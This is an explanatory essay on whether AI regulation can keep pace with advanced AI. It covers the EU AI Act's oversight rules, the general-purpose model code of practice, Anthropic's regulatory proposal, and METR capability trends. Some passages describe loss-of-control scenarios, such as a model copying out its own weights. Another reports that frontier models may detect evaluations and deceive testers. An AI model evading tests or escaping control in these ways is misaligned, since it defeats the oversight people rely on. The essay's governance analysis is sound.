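# Can regulation move fast enough to keep advanced AI under human control?

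## What would regulation "at the speed of data" be, and what counts as human control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and technical standards that govern how people build, sell and use AI systems. Regulation matters more as these systems take over more decisions, but many people worry that the rules will come too late, because legislatures often need years to pass a law while AI developers release new models every few months.

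Some people think humans will stay in charge of advanced AI if governments and standards bodies coordinate their rules and revise them as fast as the technology changes, "at the speed of data" rather than at the speed of legislation. Both "the speed of data" and "in charge" are vague, and the claim's plausibility depends a good deal on how one reads them.

### The speed of data

"At the speed of data" is a slogan, not a legal term. The World Economic Forum used a similar phrase, "Regulating at the Speed of Code", as the title of a session in January 2026. People who use such phrases may mean that lawmakers should revise rules as quickly as AI changes (fast revision), or that machines should apply and check the rules in real time (real-time checking).

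Fast revision means updating the text of the rules quickly. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argues that regulators should follow the example of technology companies, which replaced top-down orders with "agile" management, with more collaboration and quicker responses. The United Arab Emirates is trying something similar. According to Digital Watch's *Regulating at the Speed of Code* (2026), the minister Maryam Al Hammadi told the Forum session that hundreds of teams had updated 90% of the country's laws by hand in four years. The government has since started a two-year project to build an AI model that reads public comment on a law, compares court rulings with its text, looks for requirements that are too heavy, and suggests amendments.

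A government that can tighten a rule in a week can remove it just as quickly, though. Argentina's minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, sat on the same panel and described removing 13,500 regulations. The only task he mentioned on AI was to make sure that no AI law appears.

Real-time checking speeds up enforcement without changing the text of the rules. The idea is most familiar from finance, where Hofmann, Zetzsche and Pflücke, in *The Changing Nature of ‘Regulation by Information’*, describe regulatory technology ("RegTech") that feeds data directly into the regulator's work. It is attractive because bank examiners come on a schedule and trouble can arise between visits, as Brookings' *The case for placing AI at the heart of digitally robust financial regulation* points out. Some automatic checks also act on what they detect. A circuit-breaker on a stock exchange, for example,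 slows or stops trading without waiting for an official. The law professor Simon Chesterman, in an article that PYMNTS excerpted, doubted that such mechanisms could handle all the problems that fast AI systems raise. In the Emirates, Al Hammadi said, AI may report a breach but will not impose the penalty.

Checking compliance quickly does not make up for updating rules slowly, or the reverse. A regulator with perfect real-time checking and an outdated rule will still be enforcing an outdated rule. If the regulator rewrites the rule every month but inspects only every other year, the rule may be excellent, but the regulator won't know whether companies follow it.

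### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The complaint behind the slogan is known as the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cite Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Moses (2007) for the term and attribute the lag to how legal institutions work. Speakers at a Hoover Institution event said that if a rule takes two years to make, the technology will look very different by the time the rule takes effect.

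A law can fall behind technology without anyone breaking it. Chesterman (2020) gives the example of divorce records. They were notionally public, but neighbours were unlikely to read them because the only copy was on paper in a government office. Once computers made such records searchable, the same rule on public access exposed people whom it had in practice protected.

Faster lawmaking would help with that. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, also describes another pacing problem, which is that safety research trails behind what AI systems can do. Faster lawmaking would do less about this one, because a regulator who can rewrite a rule overnight still has to know what to write. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the ITU that the science of AI alignment and control, meaning how to give a system the goals its makers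 intend and keep it in check, was "mostly nonexistent". Other researchers would put it less harshly.

This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 work. People can easily change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) places AI at the early stage because nobody knows the long-term effects of the influence it already has on all kinds of human decisions. But AI may be at the late stage too. Carvão and colleagues note that many risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, became apparent only after its wide release.

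The pacing problem is a reason to regulate quickly, but the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to expect that hurried rules will contain bad guesses. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed early mandates can freeze those guesses into law. Making rules early and revising them often seems a decent way to address this, and Georgetown Law (2025) proposes a version in which regulators get the power to act sooner and to experiment. But fast revision doesn't solve entrenchment. Once hospitals and banks have built their work around a system, removing it is expensive, even if the rules can be rewritten quickly.

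### Kinds of rule

How fast anyone can revise a rule depends partly on who made it. Four kinds come up constantly in arguments about AI.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone the law covers, until the legislature amends or repeals it |
| Delegated rule | An agency or the executive, using powers that a statute gives it | Everyone the rule covers, within the limits of those powers |
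| Technical standard | A standards body, mostly through committees of industry members | Nobody, unless a law or a contract relies on it |
| Voluntary code | A company, an industry group or a set of governments | Those who sign up, and usually only through their reputation |

The United States has long delegated regulation to agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission (1887) and the Federal Trade Commission (1914). Carvão and colleagues describe this model as technical expertise at some distance from politics.

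Technical standards tell engineers and managers how to build, test or run something. Industries first used them to settle their own technical questions; Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* gives the example of the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. Voluntary standards can still have a strong influence on companies. According to United Nations University, hundreds of thousands of companies in more than 170 countries have adopted environmental standards at considerable expense. Standards and codes together are often called "soft law". Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* proposes relying on soft law for most uses of AI, with government regulation playing a larger part in a small group of dangerous uses, such as self-driving cars.

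The options lower in the table are not always faster, since ITU lists the time that standards take as a pacing problem of its own. Moving down the table also shifts decisions from parliaments, which answer to voters, to standards committees, which answer mostly to their members, most of whom come from industry. Someone who wants quicker rules in order to keep humans in control should care about who makes them.

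### Human control

Human control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems, and to decide as a society how to develop and use them. It covers three different abilities: a person's ability to override a single decision, the ability of an operator, such as the company that runs a system, to correct it or shut it down, and a society's ability to decide what companies build. The narrower term "human oversight" refers to a named person's duty and means to watch a particular AI system and to override or stop it.

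Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, run its servers. The agent installs updates, moves data and gives staff access to files. When it proposes deleting an old backup, an engineer reviews the proposal and overrides it, and the agent leaves the backup alone.

To shut the agent down, the company would need an off switch that the agent can't get around and people who still know how to run the servers by hand. If those people left two years ago, nobody will dare to use the switch, even if it works.

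Now suppose that the agent's developer is training a much more capable successor, and that hospitals, banks and the local power company have already ordered it. No legislature has voted on whether this is acceptable and no regulator has tested the thing. The power company's customers have no say at all. The engineer can refuse a hundred deletions a day without affecting any of this. (The reverse can happen too. A parliament might approve such agents after long public debate, and the agents might then work so fast that no engineer could check a single decision.)

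People who argue about human control often misunderstand each other because they have different abilities in mind. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports how several hundred experts answered a question about control that Pew Research Center and Elon University asked in 2022. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, was not very concerned because he thought humans would be able to override the machine in most cases. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real issue was which humans are in control. In an essay published with the results, the consultant Seth Finkelstein complained that the survey had left out an obvious possibility, that a few people would control the systems and, through them, everyone else's choices. Atkinson and Finkelstein could both be right, because everyone might be able to override the machines while very few people decide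 what an override can change.

Even a human override gives people less control than it seems to. Stephen Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, expected that people could generally overrule an automated shopping assistant, but that sellers' AI systems would still pick the options on offer. The network engineer Russ White wanted a human override on every machine decision but doubted that people would use it. Tom Wolzein, a media executive, told Pew Research Center that without laws and real enforcement, companies would save money by removing the human even from systems with a "human intervention" button. Wolzein also warned that if everything the human sees comes from AI, a careful and ethical decision can still be a bad one.

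### What experts expected in 2022

The canvassing ran online from 29 June to 8 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and 540 people answered. The question was whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed "to allow humans to easily be in control" of "most tech-aided decision ...". Of the respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

These figures deserve only modest weight. Anderson and Rainie say the sample was not random, so the split applies to those 540 people, not to experts in general. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave humans in control, so the group may include people who hoped for this without predicting it. The question was also about product design and people's own lives, so someone could expect strong laws on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and still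 answer no.

The written answers are more useful because many of them discuss regulation directly. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. Marija Slavkovik, of the University of Bergen, saw legislation around the world moving towards tighter governance of automated decisions and expected no reason for the trend to stop. Adam Nagy, at Harvard, was cautiously optimistic that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would lead other jurisdictions to adopt similar rules.

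Alan Inouye of the American Library Association, by contrast, expected technology to go on outpacing the law for another decade or two, perhaps by more than before, unless something very bad happened in public. Inouye argued that political polarisation makes new laws harder to pass, and an unnamed technology entrepreneur also blamed polarisation. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach pointed out that the development and deployment of autonomous weapons continued even though two big standards bodies, the IEEE and the ISO, were already calling for human agency to be central. Wallach thought it would probably take a disaster to change the law. Europe did later pass its AI Act, as the optimists had expected.

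Later surveys asked different questions and found similar unease. In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), about one in five experts said AI will "definitely" stay in human control, and regulation was the most popular answer to what would move AI in a good direction. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the American public and AI experts both wanted more personal control and worried that regulation would fall short. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) surveyed 386 experts, again not a random sample, and found that their greatest worry was the loss of human agency. About 56% expected AI, once it is significantly more advanced, to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. This figure matches the 56% from 2022 only by coincidence, and the wording includes influence, which is much weaker than control.

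Of the 2022 answers, the one from Daniel Schiff of Purdue University bears most directly on the optimistic claim. Schiff expected that by 2035 the AI Act would have gone through years of revision, other countries would have copied parts of it, and voluntary standards would have matured. But most people, especially vulnerable people, would still have little meaningful control over the systems that affect them. Schiff cited the European Union's data protection regulation, which gave people new rights, though most people mainly noticed more pop-up boxes to click away. Similarly, a public register of government algorithms could be useful to watchdogs but unread by nearly everyone else. Schiff proposed changing the defaults, so that a person who clicks "OK" without reading gets the protective option and anything riskier needs active consent. That would require government and industry to work together,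 and Schiff doubted this would happen soon unless their work could keep pace with the pressure to innovate.

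## How are rules and standards supposed to keep people in charge of AI?

Schiff's prediction is awkward for optimists about regulation because in it the laws arrive and most people still have little control. An optimist therefore has to explain how a rule on paper leads to a person who can stop a machine. The explanation seems to need six premises:

1. Companies and other organisations decide how to build and deploy AI. This sounds trivial, but if competition forces every developer to release early, or if AI systems come to do most of the research, the law has less of a decision to influence. Attempts to slow AI development are good evidence here, because they show whether developers are able to hold back.
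2. Law can change those decisions. Companies spend a lot on obeying laws, but they also lobby against them, delay them and sue. The record of what companies did when governments used powers they already had is a better test than what legislators promised.
3. Standards can turn broad duties into testable ones. This depends on whether standards bodies finish in time, and on whether anyone knows how to test for something like "effective" oversight.
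4. Authorities can detect breaches and stop a system. They need staff, access and legal powers for this, and perhaps software that checks compliance automatically.
5. Coordination keeps companies from escaping to laxer places. The record is mixed so far. Mulrenan (2026), in *Setting the standards for AI*, reports that Peru and Vietnam have based laws on the EU's AI Act, but also quotes the lawyer Sönke Lund, who thinks the EU's influence is weakest in the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The head of Siemens has threatened to move €1 billion of AI investment to those two countries.
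6. All of this happens before people lose control. The speed of AI progress compared with the speed of lawmaking bears on this, and so does evidence on how well human overseers perform, since a timely rule that puts a helpless person in front of a screen doesn't preserve much control.

None of these premises is unreasonable, but the argument needs all of them. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all of them are true at about 26%. The right number may be higher because the premises probably aren't independent. For example, a government that can coordinate with its neighbours can probably also run a decent inspectorate. People might also stay in control for reasons that have little to do with law, such as companies being unusually careful.

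### From a legal duty to a fine

The EU's AI Act is a good example of the premises in practice because it tries to connect duties, standards, checks and penalties in one law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

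Suppose a software company (the "provider") sells a supermarket chain (the "deployer") a program that ranks job applicants. The supermarket can't escape the high-risk rules just by having a recruiter approve every ranking. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it doesn't make a system low-risk.

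The duty itself is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The software company can build the means of oversight into the program, tell the supermarket what measures to take, or do both. Either way, the measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter who oversees the program must be able to:

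- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

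For the hiring program, a safe state might mean that if a recruiter presses stop halfway through a batch, the remaining 300 rejection emails don't go out. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can get someone arrested or deported.

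The supermarket has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the program on them. If the recruiter notices that the program ranks nearly everyone over 50 at the bottom, the supermarket may have reason to think the program endangers people's rights. If so, it must suspend the program and inform the provider and the authority that supervises the market.

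Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. If a supermarket's recruiter uses AI software to screen job applications, the software company, as provider, must enable the recruiter to stay aware of automation bias. But the supermarket, as deployer, decides how many applications the recruiter has to get through in an hour. No rule obliges the recruiter to override the software. The text of the law can't establish whether people in that position catch errors, which is an empirical question.

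"Effectively" is also hard to test. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists human abilities among the key requirements of Article 14. Several of these, such as understanding a system's limits and remaining aware of one's own overtrust, are states of mind, which are much harder to check.

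The EU addresses this through harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. A standard could specify, for example, how quickly the stop button must work and what share of planted errors a trained recruiter must catch in a trial. If the Commission finds that the finished standard fits the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this leaves public authorities to prove that the system breaks the law.

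So the standard matters a lot even though it is voluntary. If the committee writes a lenient test for oversight, the software company can pass it, and the authority will then have a harder time arguing that the oversight is inadequate. Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 17* warns that large corporations can dominate the drafting because the wider consultation isn't binding. The standards are also late. As a fallback, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications". JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act* notes that these bring the same presumption, and that providers who depart from them must show that their own solution is at least as good.

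The next step is conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, most assessments are internal, and the Act requires outside control only in very limited cases. The software company would therefore usually assess its own system.

After that, supervision passes to national market surveillance authorities or to the Commission's AI Office. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also gave the Office powers to inspect and to impose repeated penalty payments until a company complies. Besides fines, the Act provides for withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching new customers, and for recall. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that recall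 can include disabling a system that deployers already have.

Fines for breaking the main high-risk duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the figures are €35 million and 7%. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

On paper, this covers the premises about law, standards and enforcement fairly well. But nobody has yet seen it work for high-risk systems, because the duties on hiring tools and similar systems start only on 2 December 2027, and those on AI in products such as medical devices and lifts on 2 August 2028. The Legal 500 article also describes a transitional rule. If the software company in the example starts selling its program in November 2027, the program stays outside these duties until the company significantly changes its design.

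### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 14 covers one system in one workplace, while separate rules in the Act cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that companies build into thousands of products. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with building biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million.

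The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign aren't presumed to comply with the Act, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard, and the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

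In outline, the company assesses the risk of losing control by first writing scenarios of how the model could escape. It then defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A hypothetical tier is the ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. The company tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed some of what the model can do. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment.

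The code is quick by the standards of law. Signatories must also report serious incidents, and the deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
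| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. They also have to estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk tier than any of their models has reached, which should give the AI Office some warning.

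But the company defines the tiers, runs the tests and decides what is acceptable. It brings in outside evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office can challenge its reasoning, but a model doesn't need the Office's approval before its release. The company only has to send the Office its full report by the day the model goes on the market. If the company is acting in good faith, the Office can let it send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

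The risk also has no settled definition. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that policymakers have no shared understanding of what "loss of control" concretely means, although the term appears in the code, a Californian law and companies' own policies. Two companies could therefore both assess it in good faith but measure different things.

The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The code partly makes up for this, since its signatories agree to assess risks during development. But a model that a developer trains and runs only inside its own laboratory may never reach the market. Developers could lose control of it there as easily as anywhere else, before the Act's rules take effect.

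### Would it work to regulate AI like aircraft or drugs?

Some supporters of regulation want outside testing and a government with the power to block releases. The best-known proposal is *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. It compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Amodei wants US regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

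Anthropic's proposal would be a big change for the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. Anthropic's proposal also goes further than one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

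The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is milder than the analogy suggests, however. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but an AI developer wouldn't need a licence for each release. It would instead regularly engage an independent evaluator to review its latest risk report. An agency could step in if the developer skipped its reports, hired an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option in the framework would require it to go to court for any of these. Anthropic gives a fair reason for limiting the agency's power: the power to block models could also be used for political favouritism.

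Aviation and drug regulation work not only because regulators can refuse approval, but also because designs are stable. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one applies to all the others, and the pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial. Engineers also test for most of the ways aircraft fail, many of which they learned from accidents. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Investigators independent of the manufacturer publish their findings, and regulators can then order a repair on every aircraft of that type.

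AI has some of this stability. A given version of a model is a fixed set of numbers, and its copies are more alike than any two aircraft. But its capabilities are less fixed. Under the European Commission's code, further training, new tools or more computing power during use can each be grounds for revising an earlier risk assessment. Developers also replace models within months, so a model may already be off the market by the time people learn from an accident.

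Not knowing how AI systems will fail is a bigger problem. Amodei reports that when Anthropic bound itself to fixed lists of safety requirements, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. This was a reason to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. The case is good for cyberattacks, where the evidence comes from Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model. It is weaker for loss of control, since he says only that serious risks from AI autonomy are perhaps not far behind.

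Tests are also less reliable when the thing being tested can detect them. A wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. But Shrivastava's *Speed to safety* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said frontier models can deceive people, including by detecting when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently after release, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

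The EU's code requires a root-cause analysis of accidents, but the company does it. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the government and would exempt the information from public-records laws. There may be good security reasons for the exemption, but other developers and the public would learn less from an accident than they do in aviation. And once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can recall it the way regulators can ground an aircraft.

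The EU already leaves AI inside aircraft mostly to aviation law, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a similar move for AI inside machinery. This is sensible when a product has a specific purpose. For example, it's clear what a landing system has to do and what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model has no single job to test it against.

Supporters can reasonably reply that early aviation regulators didn't know the failure modes either, and learned them through certification and investigation. Anthropic concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist and proposes to fund and license one, which is roughly how a new inspectorate has to start. Engineers also have methods for finding hazards before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of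 these to AI. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, so the analyst maps who controls what, with what feedback, and looks for places where an instruction could be wrong, late or ignored. This doesn't require data from past accidents, although it will probably miss failures that nobody can imagine.

Another reply draws on the drug analogy. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed what it did to patients. Regulators might likewise judge a model by its behaviour without understanding how it works internally. But a model, unlike a drug, might behave better while it is being tested. Drug trials are also slow. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through regulation and, in the same essay, asks for faster approvals because he expects AI to produce more and better drugs. Several generations of frontier models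 would become obsolete in that time, so supporters presumably want AI regulators to have the same power to refuse approval but to decide faster.

Regulators can learn from accidents for most of the harms that AI might cause. This argument is much weaker for loss of control, because investigators and the rest of aviation survive a plane crash, but people might not be able to recover after losing control of AI. Amodei accepts a version of this point. He applies the aircraft analogy to the current stage, and expects that governments may need more aggressive measures than testing and blocking if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

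## How much faster does AI change than the law?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems start in August 2028. Whether that is too slow depends on how much AI changes in the meantime, which is much harder to measure than how long a law takes.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure is the "time horizon", from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the time humans need rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that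 curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's time horizon estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months from 2019 to 2025, but recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of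 four months and reports that METR's November 2026 update still found exponential growth in some abilities.

The estimates have become less reliable as the models have improved. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks but still concludes that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

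Models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results should reassure regulators more about some dangers than others. Cyberattacks are close to the kind of task on which AI improves fastest, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Running a company or a long political campaign seems to need more of the judgement that models lack.

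There is also evidence that the pace of AI progress is rising. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as it had before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

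The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI itself now causes most of the acceleration. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That is much larger than the speedup in scores, probably partly because staff overestimate the help they get and partly because much of it never turns into better models.

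The field as a whole seems to have sped up less than Anthropic has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Some of Anthropic's gain may also come from higher spending. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but companies also spend money on other things. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

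This secrecy also means that a legislator who follows only the products on sale may notice an acceleration months after it has started. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) On the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

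Individual tests can become obsolete quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that people could solve all of the games. Every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The OpenAI features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and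 100% in the OpenAI one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in another post.

The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison with March, but a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is still very large. The result doesn't show that models can now handle any unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

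### How long laws take

The AI Act took about 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in July 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act takes full effect in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

The Act was less outdated when it was published than one might expect after 39 months. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators added some after the release of ChatGPT and reached a political agreement in December 2023. Those rules were about seven months old when the EU published the Act. A long legislative process can be useful because legislators can correct a bill while they are still debating it.

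Other legislatures have been faster. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a law on frontier models, in January 2025. The governor signed it in September, and it came into force on 1 January 2026, just under a year after it was introduced. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. One could also reasonably count from February 2024, when Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September. By that count, California took almost two years, and the law that came into force was weaker than the first bill.

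China was faster still with its interim measures on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August, when ChatGPT was less than nine months old. But the comparison with the EU is uneven, because the Chinese measures are a delegated rule. The agency already had powers under laws on cybersecurity and data, so it didn't need a legislature to vote. The public had one month to comment on the draft. If human control includes a society's ability to make decisions about AI, China gained some of its speed by giving up some of that control.

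### What the doubling arithmetic means

If a law takes L months to make and the time horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) while lawmakers work.

For the AI Act, L is 39 months. With the older doubling time of seven months, that is 39/7, or about 5.6 doublings, which means 47-fold growth. With a doubling time of four months, it is about 9.8 doublings, or 860-fold growth. Four months is the most recent figure for the trend, so 860-fold is a reasonable estimate for a law that takes as long today. The table shows the same calculation for the other laws.

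| Law and period | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to publication (April 2021 to July 2024) | 39 | 47-fold | 860-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to full effect (April 2021 to August 2028) | 87 | 5,500-fold | 3.5 million-fold |
| EU amendment of the Act, proposal to adoption (November 2025 to July 2026) | 8 | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| California's SB 53, bill to force (January 2025 to January 2026) | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
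| China's generative AI measures, draft to force (April to August 2023) | 4 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |

The figure of 860 isn't far from the growth METR estimates for a similar period. Just over 38 months passed between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.6, and in that time the horizon grew 1,440-fold, from 30 seconds to 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, so the true factor could be anywhere from 600 to about 7,900.

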